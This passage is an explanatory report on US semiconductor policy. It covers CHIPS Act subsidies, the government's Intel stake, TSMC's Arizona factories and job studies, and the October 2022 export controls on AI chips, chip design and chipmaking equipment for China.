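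For example, TSMC makes 16 nm chips in Nanjing. Even if BIS licensed every machine TSMC wanted for that factory, the company could not add production space that raised capacity by more than 5 percent without risking its CHIPS Act award. Unlike the foreign direct product rule, the guardrails apply through a contract that TSMC chose to sign, so they do not bind Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC, which can build as many factories as they can equip.

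The rules mattered most to the South Korean recipients. Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix a large share of its DRAM in Wuxi. Both took the subsidies, though they had lobbied for looser limits.

### The awards and the turn to AI

In February 2024 Raimondo said that AI would be the defining technology of the generation and that a country could not lead in it without making leading-edge chips. Carrying out the CHIPS Act, she said, had therefore become much more important. She planned to spend about $28 billion of the $39 billion on advanced chips and wanted the United States to go from making none of the world's most advanced processors in 2022 to making 20 percent of them by 2030.

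By the end of January 2025 the department had awarded up to $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies for 40 projects. The Congressional Research Service calculated that about 59 percent of the award money was for advanced processors, 20 percent for advanced memory and 10 percent for current and older types of chips. Four companies received more than four-fifths of the grants.

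| Company | Grant (up to) | Main sites | Change of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon | Ohio factory moved from 2026 to 2030 |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion, plus $5 billion in loans | Arizona | Second factory moved from 2026 to 2027 |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | Idaho, New York, Virginia | First New York factory moved from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Texas | Taylor factory moved from 2024 to at least 2025 |

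All four make, or hope to make, parts for AI systems. TSMC manufactures most AI processors, Micron and Samsung sell high-bandwidth memory, and Intel wants to become a contract manufacturer for other companies' designs. In July 2025 Tesla ordered $16.5 billion worth of chips from Samsung's factory in Taylor, including Tesla's next processor for self-driving cars and robots. The grants were not strictly AI subsidies, because the same factories can also make chips for phones and ordinary computers, but they paid for the kind of manufacturing that AI turned out to need most.

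In March 2025, President Trump told Congress to get rid of the act and use the remaining money to reduce the debt, arguing that tariffs would bring factories to the United States at no cost. Congress kept the act and increased its tax credit that summer. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, began renegotiating the awards. He said a grant of 4 percent or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate than what the Biden administration had agreed to. TSMC and Micron got below that level by promising to invest more, even though Micron's award grew by $275 million. Samsung's grant was still 12.8 percent of its planned investment. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not identify any award for a commercial factory that the government had publicly canceled or reduced, but 12 companies with preliminary agreements from the Biden years still had no final award.

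### The government becomes a shareholder

Intel was the last American company trying to make the most advanced processors. It lost $18.8 billion in 2024, had few outside customers for its factories and was cutting thousands of jobs. On August 22, 2025, the Trump administration announced that the government would take about 10 percent of the company.

The government bought its stake with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid out. Of this, $5.7 billion came from Intel's factory award and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program under the act that pays for a protected supply of military chips. The government received 433 million new shares at $20.47 each. Intel's shares had closed that day at $24.80, so the stake was worth about $10.7 billion. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It can also buy another 5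 percent at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. Intel's chief financial officer said this option was meant to discourage the company from selling the business.

In return, Intel no longer has to meet the milestones in its factory award. This weakened the original purpose of the money, which was to pay Intel for building factories under the 2024 contract. The new contract gives Intel the $5.7 billion whether or not it finishes its plant in Ohio. Intel had said in July 2025 that it might cancel the plant if it could not find more customers, but work was continuing in June 2026.

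Opinion on the stake did not follow party lines. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, called it a step toward socialism. Sanders, who had opposed the CHIPS Act as a gift to profitable corporations, supported it. In 2022 he and Senator Elizabeth Warren had tried to require recipients to give the government shares or similar rights, arguing that taxpayers who carry the risk should share in the gains. The Biden administration had partly done this by requiring companies with awards above $150 million to return part of any profits well beyond their forecasts, but the Intel deal dropped that requirement as well.

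Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service feared "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism." The government's stake in Intel carries this danger because the Commerce Department holds the shares, and one of its offices, BIS, decides whether Intel and its competitors may sell chips to China. Officials could also press American companies to place orders with Intel. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and develop products with it. The two companies had commercial reasons for the deal, and there is no public proof that the government arranged it, but the government's stake makes that suspicion hard to dispel.

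The deal may also be open to legal challenge. Congress had authorized grants, cooperative agreements, loans and loan guarantees, but had not mentioned buying shares. Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or a later administration could void the deal.

In August 2025 the department said it would take back $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit that the Biden administration had chosen to run the act's main research center. It also began seeking shares in companies other than Intel. In December it signed a letter of intent to give $150 million to xLight, a start-up developing a new light source for EUV lithography, in exchange for shares. In January 2026 it proposed $277 million in grants and up to $1.3 billion in loans for USA Rare Earth, which mines and processes metals used in magnets, again for a stake. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent worth $874 million with seven more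 companies on similar terms. GlobalFoundries has said that it received its award without giving up shares. The department has published no general rule for when a company must give up shares, which is one reason some people fear favoritism.

### TSMC in Arizona

When TSMC announced its first Phoenix factory in 2020, it planned to spend $12 billion. It raised this to $40 billion in December 2022, when it added a second factory (TSMC, 2022), and to $65 billion in April 2024, when it reached its preliminary agreement with the Commerce Department. At the White House in March 2025, it promised another $100 billion, which brought the plan to six chip factories, two packaging plants and a research center.

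The latest increase came in July 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) put the total at $265 billion, for 12 factories and packaging plants, and attributed the new money to a trade deal with Taiwan. Under that deal, reached in January 2026, the United States lowered its tariff on most Taiwanese goods to 15 percent and allowed companies that build chip factories in the United States to import a certain quantity of chips without paying any new chip tariffs. TSMC's grant has not grown since 2024, so it has fallen from about 10 percent of the planned investment to about 2.5 percent.

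President Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth factory on December 4, 2026. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, joked that each time he met the president he had to add $100 billion. Trump then announced a total of $365 billion and corrected Lutnick for using a lower figure. Some news organizations reported a new investment, including Fox Business in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026). *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) reported that TSMC said afterward the total was still $265 billion. That figure is itself a pledge that extends well into the 2030s. The ceremony took place less than four weeks before the deadline for the tax credit. TSMC has not said that the deadline affected the date, but a 35 percent credit is a strong reason to break ground in December rather than January.

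One factory is running so far and, according to TrendForce, has produced chips in high volume since the last quarter of 2024. TSMC planned to install machines in the second factory during 2026 and start volume production there in the second half of 2027. A third factory was under construction by January 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026) reported that TSMC employed 3,500 people at the site and that its customers there included Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm.

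The factory's most important AI product is Nvidia's Blackwell. *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the ceremony, confirmed that the site makes wafers for these chips. AMD also uses the factory for its EPYC processors, which run servers, including those that house AI chips. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said at the ceremony that the company had shipped millions of EPYC processors containing chips from Arizona, according to *魏哲家笑稱每次見川普都要增加1千億美元投資 川普順勢稱台積電要投資3650億美元* (愛傳媒, 2026).

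Blackwell wafers made in Phoenix still need packaging before they can be used as AI chips. TSMC's plants for CoWoS, the packaging method that joins processors to high-bandwidth memory, are in Taiwan. The wafers therefore cross the Pacific, and the finished processors may return for use in American data centers. Tom's Hardware considered packaging arguably the more consequential half of TSMC's plan, because CoWoS capacity limits the supply of AI chips more than wafer production does. Packaging in Arizona would give TSMC's customers a domestic path from wafer to finished AI processor for the first time.

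Brown (2026) reported in *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* that TSMC plans to open its Arizona packaging plant by 2029. Amkor, an American packaging company with a $407 million award, is building a plant nearby in Peoria but has postponed its opening from 2027 to 2028. If a war closed Taiwan's ports before these plants open, the Phoenix factory could keep making Blackwell wafers, but Nvidia would struggle to turn them into products.

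Arizona also trails Taiwan in manufacturing technology. The first Arizona factory makes chips with a 4 nm process, while TSMC already sells 2 nm chips made in Taiwan. Nvidia's newer Rubin processors need a 3 nm process, which will not reach volume production in Arizona until the second factory opens. TSMC intends to bring 2 nm and its next process, A14, to Arizona later.

### Jobs, delays and costs

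The best-known estimate of the act's effect on employment comes from *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in January. The economists compared changes in employment between groups of counties rather than counting new jobs, because chipmakers might have made some of those hires without the act. One comparison was between counties that already had chip facilities and counties with other high-tech industries. The other was between counties with chip factories, which were to receive most of the money, and counties that had only other kinds of chip facilities, such as design offices.

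The first comparison suggests a gain of 110 chip industry jobs per affected county, and the second suggests 180. Scaled up to the country, these gains amount to about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the industry. The paper also estimates 15,000 to 30,000 jobs in related fields such as construction. An earlier version put the number in related fields at 28,000 to 35,000, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain that estimate is. The paper describes both totals as rough calculations.

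Hiring began to rise around June 2021, when the Senate passed its competition bill, more than a year before the CHIPS Act was signed. The paper concludes that companies hired in anticipation of the subsidies. But the chip shortage could also explain the hiring, since factories everywhere were running at full capacity at the time. The second comparison reduces this problem because both groups of counties had chip companies, but it doesn't remove it, since a shortage gives a factory more reason to hire than it gives a design office.

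*Where the CHIPS Fall*, an August 2026 working paper by Wu and Liu from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied only Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix and where TSMC and Intel have together committed about $300 billion. For each industry, it compared Maricopa with a weighted mix of up to 40 similar counties, with weights chosen to match Maricopa's employment before TSMC broke ground in April 2021. It then measured how far Maricopa's employment diverged from that of the comparison group.

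By 2025 Maricopa had about 14,900 more construction jobs than the comparison predicted, and about 11,600 more in industries that supply chip factories, mostly in wholesale trade and technical services. Chipmaking itself showed no measurable gain in jobs. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people, but Intel was cutting its Arizona workforce at the same time. Advanced factories also employ few people for their cost. The average American chip company invests about $100,000 per employee, six times as much as manufacturers in general.

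Wu and Liu divided the federal grants by the number of jobs and got about $550,000 per job, or close to $1 million with the tax credit. Earlier studies of government stimulus spending found $22,000 to $125,000 per job. Both of Wu and Liu's figures are rough. Their grant total of $14.5 billion adds up TSMC's and Intel's entire awards, although Intel's also covers factories in three other states, so the cost in grants was probably lower. Their tax credit estimate is probably too low, because it uses the companies' original budgets of $12 billion and $20 billion for their first new factories. Less than a quarter of the promised investment had taken place, so the cost per job should fall as more factories open, although many of the construction jobs will end. The act looks expensive as a jobs program. Its supporters can answer that it was mainly meant to buy a secure supply of chips, but nobody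 has convincingly estimated how much that is worth.

Delays have been common. Samsung and TSMC postponed factories while waiting for the department to settle their awards. TSMC announced in 2023 that its first factory would slip to 2025 because it could not find enough workers to install the machines, and building unions objected when it proposed to bring some from Taiwan. TSMC and the unions reached an agreement that December, and the factory opened in late 2024, ahead of the revised schedule. In New York, Micron's plan to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands required a long environmental review. Intel delayed its Ohio plant for lack of demand. Some critics also blamed the Biden administration for adding too many conditions, such as child care plans for larger projects, to a program meant to build factories quickly.

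But in late 2025 TSMC moved up the opening of its second factory from 2028 to 2027, and an executive gave "AI-related demand from our customers" as the reason.

American production remains more expensive. Su said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost AMD between 5 and 20 percent more than those from Taiwan. The difference matters less for AI chips than for most products, such as cheap chips for cars, because Nvidia sells a finished processor for many times what it pays TSMC.

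### Whether the companies would have built anyway

If TSMC and Intel would have built the same factories without subsidies, the government wasted its money. The dates offer some evidence that they would have. TSMC chose Arizona in May 2020, and Intel announced its new factories there in March 2021, both well before Congress provided any funds. TSMC's two later pledges of $100 billion brought it no additional grant. They followed the start of the AI boom and threats of tariffs on foreign chips.

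But the companies knew when they made their early decisions that Congress might subsidize them. Federal officials had been negotiating with chipmakers since 2019, and when TSMC announced the first factory, it said it was counting on American government support. GlobalFoundries promised a new factory in New York in 2021 and then, according to local news reports, waited for the act to pass before submitting its construction plans. In June 2022 Intel indefinitely postponed the groundbreaking ceremony for its Ohio factory, citing the delay in Congress. Companies seeking subsidies have an incentive to make such threats, so these episodes do not prove that the factories depended on the act. Still, the cost gap was large enough that some of the threats were probably sincere.

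Most likely, the subsidies mattered a good deal for the first factories, and AI demand, tariffs and the tax credit account for much of the growth since. The first factories also made the later ones easier to build, because TSMC now has trained workers, permits and suppliers in Phoenix. Raimondo said after the December ceremony that she was glad the Trump administration had chosen to build on the act instead of repealing it.

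### Taiwan's "silicon shield"

Many people in Taiwan fear that the Arizona factories give the United States less reason to defend the island. They believe Taiwan's chip industry acts as a "silicon shield", because China would hurt its own economy by attacking and the United States would have to defend its chip supply. When TSMC announced its $100 billion expansion in March 2025, Taiwan's former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of selling the company to Trump as a protection fee.

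The figures do not yet support this. In 2025, TSMC said its $165 billion plan would eventually put about 30 percent of its capacity for chips at 2 nm and below in Arizona. Most of the rest would remain in Taiwan, along with the company's main research teams. The July 2026 expansion may raise Arizona's share. Lutnick has pressed for much more. In September 2025, he suggested that the United States should make half of the chips it needs, but Taiwan's government rejected an even split.

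How much the shield protects Taiwan is also uncertain. China claimed Taiwan for decades before TSMC existed, and its leaders may not let the loss of chips decide what they do. The United States has other reasons to care about the island, including its position on the sea routes to Japan. American dependence on Taiwan's chips can also work against Taiwan. A president who knew that a war would cut off the supply of AI chips and cause a recession might be more willing to make concessions to China to avoid war. With chip factories at home, the United States could hold out longer in a blockade, which might make China less inclined to try one.

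Both effects could be real, but nothing since 2020 has allowed anyone to measure them. The answer also depends on when packaging plants open in Arizona. Until then, the United States will need Taiwan for nearly every advanced AI chip it uses, including those whose wafers are made in Phoenix.

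## The October 2022 controls on AI chips and chipmaking

About five weeks after President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a few chip generations ahead of its competitors. Three weeks later, on October 7, 2022, BIS applied this policy to China. Its new rule restricted sales of AI chips to China, made it harder for Chinese companies to design and make them, and cut off American parts for Chinese chipmaking machines.

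### "As large of a lead as possible"

Sullivan spoke on September 16 at a conference of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had set up to continue the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He singled out computing technologies (including chips and AI), biotechnology and clean energy. In the White House's published text, he described the earlier policy as a "sliding scale" that required the United States to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For advanced processors and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible."

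The sanctions on Russia had encouraged Sullivan. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off much of Russia's supply of advanced technology, and Sullivan said Russia had resorted to putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and weaken its forces over time, as well as keep a technology from spreading. But China was a harder target. Gregory Allen, in the CSIS analysis, attributed the success of the Russian controls largely to the participation of every major chip-producing country except China. Russia also had no chip industry comparable to China's.

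In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, Schneider and Zhang (2022) interviewed Wolf, a lawyer who had been a senior export control official in the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017. Wolf explained that since the mid-1990s, the United States and its allies had mostly controlled items with an identifiable connection to weapons. Sullivan was proposing to control ordinary commercial technologies as well, because a country needs them to modernize its armed forces and compete economically. Wolf compared this to the strategic controls of the Cold War. Although he represented many of the companies that the October rule affected, he considered it a sound response to China.

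On October 12, Sullivan described the approach as "small yard, high fence," a phrase already familiar in Washington that means restricting only a few technologies, but tightly. The rule partly fit this description. It covered a small share of the chips on the market and left most trade in older chips alone, but it applied to every buyer in China, and its limits on machine parts extended to equipment for making quite old chips.

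### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

BIS had begun to restrict AI chips before Sullivan gave his speech. On August 26, 2022, it told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported that the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that at least matched the A100 in both peak performance and connection speed. The government cited the risk of military use. AMD received similar instructions. It could no longer sell its MI250 to China but believed the older MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

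BIS imposed these requirements through an "is informed" letter, as it had done with SMIC's suppliers in 2020. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) noted that BIS rarely uses such letters. They take effect at once, but each binds only the company that receives it. Another company could sell an equivalent chip until BIS wrote to it too, whereas the October rule set a limit for all sellers.

### How fast a chip may be

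The rule created the control number 3A090 for advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) required a license to send a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

1. its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, is at least 4,800;
2. it can exchange data with other chips, apart from memory, at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions.

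The rule's example is a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits gives 4,800 in both cases. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, so a limit on operations alone would have depended on which length officials chose. Multiplying by the length largely removes this problem.

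BIS measures a chip by the highest speed its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Nvidia's A100 data sheet (2021) lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and multiplying speed by bit length gives 4,992 in both cases. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but those don't count under the rule. The A100's links run at 600 GB/s. The chip therefore exceeded the first limit by 4 percent and met the second exactly. BIS evidently set both limits to fit the A100, which it had already used as the standard in its August letter.

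In November Nvidia confirmed that it was selling Chinese customers a substitute, the A800. *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022) reported that its links ran at 400 GB/s. The A800 was otherwise essentially the same as the chip it replaced.

| Chip | Operations × bit length | Links to other chips | License needed for China in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
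| A100 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes |
| A800 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No |
| RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games | about 660 × 8 = 5,280 | about 64 GB/s | No |

The rule also covers chips that a customer could program to exceed the limits, so Nvidia told reporters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" them. The company said production of the chip had begun in the third quarter. Nvidia may have started work on the A800 before October 7, since it could already tell from the August letter that a chip with slower links would not be restricted.

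The second condition let officials leave the video game market uncontrolled, including cards such as the RTX 4090, which was faster than an A100 by BIS's measure but a poor choice for linking thousands of chips together. The A800 exposed a weakness in this condition. An analyst told Lee that its slower links were a clear downgrade for a data center with thousands of chips, but the loss depends on how much time the chips spend exchanging data. If they spend a fifth of a training run waiting for data from one another, links that are a third slower lengthen the run by only about 10 percent, and engineers can reduce this further by scheduling calculations during the transfers. Nvidia made the same change to the H100. In October 2023, the Biden administration moved to stop sales of both substitutes, as Fortune (2023) reported.

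Allen expected officials to keep the limits fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so that China would fall further behind each year. By contrast, the government had kept raising its old limits on computer exports.

### Sending a design out of China

Chinese companies that could not buy AI chips could still design their own. The second part Allen identifies is the attempt to stop this by controlling American chip-design software. The rule did so mostly by restricting what a Chinese company could do with a finished design. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022) divides the rule into five parts but does not list design software as one of them.

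A Chinese company that uses American software to design a chip above the limits needs a US license to send the design from China to TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture, because the design is a product of that software. TSMC then needs another license to ship the finished chip to China, under a new version of the foreign direct product rule that covers AI chips for any Chinese customer. BIS had used an earlier version only against Huawei. The finished chip would need a license even if the company had used pirated design software, because TSMC's factories contain American machines.

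Alibaba and Biren Technology, a Chinese designer of AI chips, soon announced that they would slow down chips they were developing, presumably so that foreign factories could continue to make them.

The rule was stricter for 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List. They included the National University of Defense Technology, seven supercomputing centers, the processor designer Phytium, and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. Allen concluded that these organizations could no longer have chips of any type made abroad. He was surprised that Cambricon, one of China's best AI chip designers, was not among them, because its customers included suppliers of supercomputers to the Chinese military. BIS added Cambricon to the Entity List that December.

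### Limits on chip factories

Chinese companies could still have their chips made in China, so the third part of the rule restricted chipmaking equipment. BIS added certain thin-film deposition machines to the control list as 3B090 and required a license to send them to any factory in China. According to Rasser and Wolf, BIS chose only machines that had no foreign equivalent at the time, and the restriction mainly affected Applied Materials and Lam Research.

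A second restriction depended on the factory rather than the machine. Exporters needed a license to send anything subject to US export law to a factory in China for use in making chips if that factory made chips at or beyond any of the following thresholds.

| Type of chip | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Processors and other logic chips | 16 or 14 nm or below, or any transistor that is not flat |
| DRAM, a computer's working memory | 18 nm half-pitch or below |
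| NAND, the flash memory used for storage | 128 layers or more |

The first threshold is based on a change in the shape of transistors. In older chips, transistors lie flat on the silicon. Intel introduced transistors with raised fins at 22 nm, and contract manufacturers such as TSMC followed at 16 and 14 nm. The part that switches the current wraps around each fin on three sides, so manufacturers can make the transistors smaller without too much current leaking. The half-pitch of a DRAM chip is half the distance between neighboring lines in its pattern, so a lower number again means finer details. NAND makers increase capacity by stacking memory cells in layers, so chips with more layers are more advanced.

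This approach avoided the "uniquely required" loophole in the 2020 restrictions on SMIC. An inspection machine that worked at both 14 and 28 nm now needed a license if it was going to a 14 nm factory, but not necessarily if it was going to one that made only 28 nm chips. Exporters who did not know what a factory made needed a license for most kinds of chipmaking equipment, materials and software.

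China's best factories had already reached some of these thresholds. SMIC was making 14 nm processors, and the memory company YMTC was making NAND with 128 layers. The controls therefore threatened existing production, because these factories would need spare parts and repairs. Allen described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill." But Chinese companies had expected restrictions and had been buying far more equipment than they needed at the time, which gave them some protection.

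For factories in China owned by companies from the United States or close partners, US officials reviewed each license application individually instead of presuming denial. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix soon received permission to keep supplying their Chinese factories for one year.

### American engineers in Chinese factories

The rule also restricted the work of "U.S. persons," which include American companies, citizens and green card holders wherever they live. From October 12 they needed a license to help make chips at a Chinese factory that exceeded the thresholds, even if the equipment was entirely foreign. The requirement covered shipping equipment, arranging shipments and repairing machines.

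The legal basis for restricting Americans' work on advanced chips in China was indirect. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control Americans' support for nuclear weapons, missiles and certain other military programs abroad. BIS announced that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to such support, even if the person helping did not know what the chips were for.

Within days of the controls, ASML and Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, took Americans off the affected work. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* reported that at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip companies were US citizens who might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. Rasser and Wolf expected the restriction on Americans to have an outsized effect because it reached production lines already running. However, it did not stop Japanese or Dutch engineers from doing the same repair work,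 and American officials were apparently not asking the Japanese and Dutch governments to forbid it.

### Parts for Chinese machines

Chinese companies could also try to build their own chipmaking machines. The fourth part of the rule required a license for American items intended for developing or producing such machines in China. Unlike the restriction on factories, it applied regardless of how advanced the machine was, so even an American valve or sensor for a machine that made decades-old types of chips needed a license.

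Allen considered this the most durable American advantage in the supply chain, because Chinese equipment makers without American components would have to recreate seventy years of work. But this part also had a gap, as Rasser and Wolf pointed out, because it did not stop companies outside the United States from shipping foreign-made parts to Chinese equipment makers. It also affected foreign companies that bought components from Chinese suppliers, apparently unintentionally, because the suppliers now needed licenses to receive the technical plans.

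### Supercomputers

The government had struggled since the 1990s with buyers who linked ordinary computers into fast ones. BIS now addressed this by requiring a license for many chips and computers below the 3A090 limits if they were going into a supercomputer in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a room 64 feet square with a 10-foot ceiling.

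About 5,100 A100s would reach the first figure, based on the higher of the two 64-bit speeds on Nvidia's data sheet. A large AI data center could therefore count as a supercomputer even if nobody intended to use it for scientific simulations. The limit on space keeps the definition from covering every big data center, but it also lets an operator avoid the definition by spreading the same machines over a larger building. The rule also applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, what the buyer plans to build.

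### Why the rule covered all of China

The United States had long prohibited sales to China of chips designed for weapons and of any item the seller knew would go into a weapon. The October rule covered unmodified commercial products. In the interview with Schneider and Zhang, Wolf said the reasoning was that a country needs advanced computers to design modern weapons, those computers need advanced chips, and making those chips requires certain machines and people who can keep the machines running. He acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of uses for all these items were commercial.

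The controls covered civilian buyers of AI chips too, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) no longer thought it could identify them. Even an American company could no longer freely supply its own data center in China with new chips above the limits. BIS said military-civil fusion had made it harder to tell which goods would end up in military programs, which weakened rules that depended on what the seller knew. Allen drew a similar lesson from the 2015 Xeon ban.

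Inspections could in theory have separated civilian buyers from military ones, but the Chinese government decided when American officials could visit. In a separate rule on the same day, BIS set deadlines for these inspections. If a government prevented an inspection for 60 days, the buyer would go on the Unverified List, which restricts purchases by companies whose good faith BIS cannot confirm. After another 60 days, the buyer could go on the Entity List. BIS added 31 Chinese organizations to the Unverified List that day.

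Foreign Affairs' *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) said Sullivan's policy practically erased the line between civilian and military uses of advanced chips and supercomputers. The government gave little public evidence that Chinese technology companies were passing AI chips to the military. Rasser and Wolf noted that most details of the military concerns were classified and urged officials to explain the danger more fully to the public and allies.

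### Before ChatGPT

BIS issued the rule 54 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the public excitement over generative AI that followed cannot have caused it. Planning for the rule had started well before it was issued. BIS head Alan Estevez told Congress in July 2022 that the bureau was reviewing its China policy, and White House officials had been discussing equipment controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments since early 2021.

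But AI was already one of the main reasons for the rule. Its introduction cites China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and warns that China could use advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to monitor its own citizens. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release for the rule, repeats these concerns. The bureau treated AI as a tool for the Chinese state and did not discuss chatbots or the possibility that AI systems themselves might become dangerous.

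The rule's performance formula also suggests that BIS was targeting AI. Simulations of nuclear explosions generally need 64-bit numbers, while developers train AI models mostly with 16-bit numbers. At 64 bits, the A100 scores 1,248 by BIS's formula, far below the limit of 4,800. A chip built purely for scientific simulation could therefore perform very well and still need no license under 3A090. BIS relied on its separate supercomputer rule to cover weapons simulation.

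Some generative AI was already in use. Schneider and Zhang illustrated their interview with a picture from Midjourney, a program that makes images from written descriptions. They had asked it for a "cyberpunk bureaucrat managing an export control regime." But few people outside the technology industry were paying attention to such programs, and officials were preparing for uses of AI they considered much more serious.

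### Acting without allies

The Biden administration consulted its allies before October 7 but did not persuade them to adopt similar controls. According to CSIS, officials admitted to reporters that American controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us." The problem was worst for chipmaking equipment. Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International could produce substitutes for some of the restricted American machines within months. Chinese factories might then have the same kinds of tools as early as 2023, and the rule would mainly have shifted sales from American companies to Japanese and Dutch ones.

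The Dutch government was willing to block sales of EUV machines and sales to military buyers, but it considered the danger from other chipmaking tools too indirect. It also had commercial reasons to hesitate, since China provided about 15 percent of ASML's revenue. Japan was more sympathetic to the American view but had no reason to act unless the Netherlands did. *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that both countries should also act because of human rights abuses in China.

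Supporters of acting first replied that longer negotiations would have given China more time to stockpile equipment and divide the allies. For similar reasons, BIS did not ask for public comment before issuing the rule. The administration could also show the Dutch and Japanese that it was serious by accepting losses for American companies first. In late October Estevez predicted an agreement in the near term, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later said it could take up to nine months. Both countries adopted their own controls in 2023, so acting first did not prevent an agreement, though it is impossible to know whether longer negotiations would have produced a better one.

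### Lost sales and the spur to Chinese industry

Nvidia warned that the restrictions could affect about $400 million in sales in one quarter, about 7 percent of its expected revenue. China accounted for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's sales, according to the South China Morning Post. Companies warned that lower revenue would leave less money for research, and that foreign manufacturers would start replacing American technology to avoid American rules. CSIS's *Export Control* also raised the concern that lower revenue would hurt research, which the policy of outpacing China depended on.

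The A800 soon reduced both Nvidia's losses and the effect of the controls. Allen suggested that the CHIPS Act might offset some of the industry's lost revenue. That would help manufacturers more than Nvidia, which could not expect much from grants to build factories.

Many people worried most that the rule would help China's chip industry. Chinese AI chip designers had struggled to win customers from Nvidia, and a ban on Nvidia's best products would give them a protected market. Critics made this argument in September, when they knew only about the letters to Nvidia and AMD. Allen agreed that a ban on chips alone would have been self-defeating, but he thought the rest of the October rule solved the problem. Even with plenty of customers, Chinese designers would still have no factory able to make competitive chips. Carrick Flynn of CSET had made much the same point in 2020.

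This reply depends on the strength of the equipment controls, which in October 2022 still lacked Dutch and Japanese support. By then, SMIC had also reportedly produced 7 nm chips without EUV machines. But Rasser and Wolf noted that China had fallen well short of its 2015 targets for domestic production despite enormous spending, and that it lacked skilled people as well as machines. CSIS cited a Boston Consulting Group estimate that a fully self-sufficient chip supply chain would cost any country $1 trillion. China had wanted to replace foreign chips for years before the rule, so critics had to show that the restrictions increased its progress as well as its determination.

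Some critics thought the government had imposed the controls too early. The compute needed for the largest AI models was doubling about every 10 months, so a ban might hurt China more if the United States waited until Chinese companies depended on far more American chips. Rasser and Wolf answered that the trend might not continue. Researchers were looking for methods that needed less compute, and if they succeeded, American control over chips would become less valuable.

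President Xi objected to the controls when he met President Biden in Bali in November, and China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization the next month. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of having "overstretched the notion of national security," according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a legal summary.

Chinese companies also had ways to obtain computing power without waiting for China's factories to improve. The rule restricted sales to China but not to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Allen imagined large Chinese cloud companies buying 10 percent more chips than they needed for dozens of data centers abroad, then smuggling the extra ones home. Rasser and Wolf pointed out that a company in China could also rent advanced chips in a foreign data center and use them over the internet, which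 was legal unless the provider knew that the work was for weapons of mass destruction.

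## Rewriting the limits for generative AI, October 2023 to January 2025

The October 2022 limits still allowed Nvidia to sell Chinese companies the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly than the A100 and H100 but trained AI models almost as well. In October 2023, BIS rewrote the limits to cover any chip useful for training large models. By January 2025, it had extended its controls to the memory in AI chips, the customers of chip factories, sales of AI chips almost anywhere in the world, and the weights of the most advanced models.

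### From supercomputers to large models

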